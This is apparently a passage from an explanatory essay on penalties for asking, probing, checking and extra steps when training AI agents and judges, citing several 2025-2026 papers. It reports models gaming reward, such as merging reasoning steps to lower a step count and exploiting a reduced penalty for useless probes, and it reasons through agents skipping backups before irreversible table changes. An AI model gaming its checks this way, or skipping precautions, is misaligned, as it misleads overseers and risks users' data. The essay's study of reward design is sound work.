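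The model was worse at choosing which questions to drop. Berant and colleagues looked at cases in the first set where raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was the best choice, and the trained model made the right change in 45% of them. Similarly, an agent could ask for confirmation at the right overall rate but often at the wrong moments. Because a correct answer was always worth 100 points, the trained model learned to respond to the penalty for taking the user's attention but not to the stakes.

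### A discount for verdicts without extra checks

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied similar penalties to checks in *VeriCUA*. They trained a judge to decide whether another agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge first looks at the agent's last screenshots. If these aren't enough to decide, it can send a probe, a second model that inspects the computer, for example by opening a settings menu.

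| Verdict | Without a probe | With a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None, or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If a probe always revealed the truth, using one would earn the judge 0.7 points. Judging from the screenshots alone earns more only if the judge has a better than 82% chance of being right. So the judge should probe when it is in real doubt and otherwise decide from the screenshots.

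However, the scores have a weakness because they penalize a wrong verdict less if the judge used a probe. If a probe reveals nothing and the judge has a 50% chance of being right either way, the judge earns an average of 0.15 points without the probe and 0.2 with it. A useless probe raises the judge's average score whenever the chance of a correct verdict is below about 57%, so in the hardest cases the reduced penalty works like a presence item. Deducting 0.3 points for a probe whatever the verdict would remove this incentive. The scores also depend only on whether the judge used a probe, so a second round of probing carries no further penalty.

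The trained judge was still more accurate than the same model without training. Across three benchmarks, its verdicts agreed 74.1% of the time with those of a program that checked the true state of the computer or phone, compared with 69.6% for the untrained model. GPT-5.4, with example prompts, agreed 68.7% of the time and used about twice as many tokens for probing. When the researchers used the judge to provide rewards for another agent, the trained judge probed in 4.28% of cases, compared with 5.70% for the untrained one. The trained judge also wrongly failed fewer successful attempts, 4.6% compared with 10.0%.

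The penalties can explain only part of this. On the desktop benchmark, the match rose from 73.7% to 79.4% when the judge learned to imitate successful examples from a larger model, before it received any of these rewards. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.0%. The researchers didn't compare penalties of different sizes. When they tested the trained judge with probes switched off, the match fell to 74.1%, so a penalty large enough to stop all probing would have erased most of the gain from training.

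### When penalties remove useful checks

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, came close to showing such a loss. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a simulated user whose first request left something out. A correct answer earned a base reward, plus a bonus that depended on how few questions the model asked and how helpful those questions were. With the full bonus, the model solved 32.7% of the problems in an average of 1.80 turns. When the bonus rewarded only asking fewer questions, the model settled on an answer too early, and its accuracy dropped to 25.1%, below the 27.5% it reached with no bonus. When the bonus depended only on helpfulness, conversations lengthened to an average of 2.63 turns.

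With the full bonus, the trained model still asked needless questions. On a separate test with labelled examples, it asked for clarification on about 29% of questions that were already clear, compared with about 10% for an untrained Llama model of similar size.

Penalties on written reasoning have a similar limit. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a moderate penalty cut the average answer on a standard set of mathematics problems from 3,374 tokens to 1,868 while accuracy stayed above 87.5%. On harder competition problems, the same penalty sharply reduced accuracy once its weight passed about 0.4, which the paper attributes to the loss of essential steps. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach an agent to avoid a tool before it has learned what the tool is good for.

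Several other experiments reduced checking without lowering accuracy. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes training that discourages a model from continuing to check after it has solved a problem. Answers to three sets of difficult questions became about 25% shorter, and accuracy rose by between 1.1% and 6.7%, partly because long rechecking sometimes leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In an example from *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), a model checked its correct answer seven more times, while one trained version checked three more times and another did not check again. Accuracy did not fall across the wider test.

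The results differ partly because they concern different kinds of checks. *APR* (2026) distinguishes checks on intermediate steps, made before there is an answer, from rechecks of an answer that has already settled, and penalizes only the rechecks. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to penalize repeating a test on the same code, but not the first test of a repair. The prompt instructions that Hu and colleagues wrote for coding agents had a similar aim and saved money without training.

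In all of these experiments, when a penalty removed a useful question or reasoning step, wrong answers became more common, which lowered the reward and let the researchers see the damage. Liang and colleagues could likewise see that their penalty for declining answerable problems also reduced justified refusals. But if a penalty removes useful backups, scores improve until an accident happens in real use. Anyone who trains with a step penalty therefore needs a separate test with planted accidents or live data, and should measure both the backup rate and the success rate there.

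### Penalties that apply only after success

Many length penalties apply only to correct answers, so that a model can't increase its reward by giving short wrong ones. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small amount for each token and a wrong answer receives 0. Even this penalty often lowers accuracy, according to the paper, partly because it doesn't fit the problem's difficulty.

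A penalty for extra steps can discourage even worthwhile precautions, because most reckless attempts succeed. An agent that changes the live table without a backup succeeds 98% of the time. If success earns 1 point and a disaster earns nothing, skipping the backup earns 0.98 points on average. Even if a backup always saved the attempt, making one would raise the average reward only if the penalty for it were less than 0.02 points. The reward doesn't reflect the 50 hours of repair work, because a ruined table and a misnamed scratch file both count as one failed task.

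Comparing each attempt with the shortest successful one makes this worse. In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and penalized each step beyond the number in the shortest correct answer to the same problem. This suits mathematics, where a short correct answer proves that the other steps weren't needed. If the task is to change the live table, the shortest success will usually be an attempt that skipped the backup and was lucky, and every careful attempt will lose points. Developers could avoid this by counting an attempt as successful only if it also included the precautions the stakes called for.

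### Steps merged to look like fewer

Wu and colleagues counted each paragraph of a model's reasoning as a step. At first the penalty worked as intended. On a set of competition problems, answers became 69.7% shorter, and accuracy stayed competitive with other methods. Later in training, the models began to merge several steps into one long paragraph, which lowered the count without saving any work. To avoid this, the researchers stopped training once answers were no longer getting shorter. They counted steps rather than tokens because token penalties can lead a model to leave out its reasoning and write only the final answer.

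An agent can merge steps by putting several commands on one line or into a script. If the reward penalizes each tool call, copying a table and deleting the old rows in one call incurs half the penalty of using two. But the agent then can't check the copy before the deletion, so it can't discover that the copy is incomplete until the old rows are gone. It has still made a backup, but an unchecked backup protects less against loss. Penalizing running time or each command would reduce the incentive to merge. Developers could also require a separate step between a backup and an irreversible change, and exempt that step from the penalty.

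A penalty can apply to the evidence an agent submits instead of the steps it takes. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) had phone agents prove that they had completed a task by submitting records of their actions and the screens that followed. A small penalty for each record discouraged them from giving the judge too much material, and they could take extra steps to get better proof. The agents came to submit about 1.5 records on average and took fewer turns. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 26.8% to 36.2% during this training, but Qwen2.5-7B's hardly changed, going from 30.2% to 30.4%. Cai and colleagues don't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the other rewards. One model that didn't write out its reasoning ended up submitting only its last screen, which proves little if the agent has already gone back to the home page.
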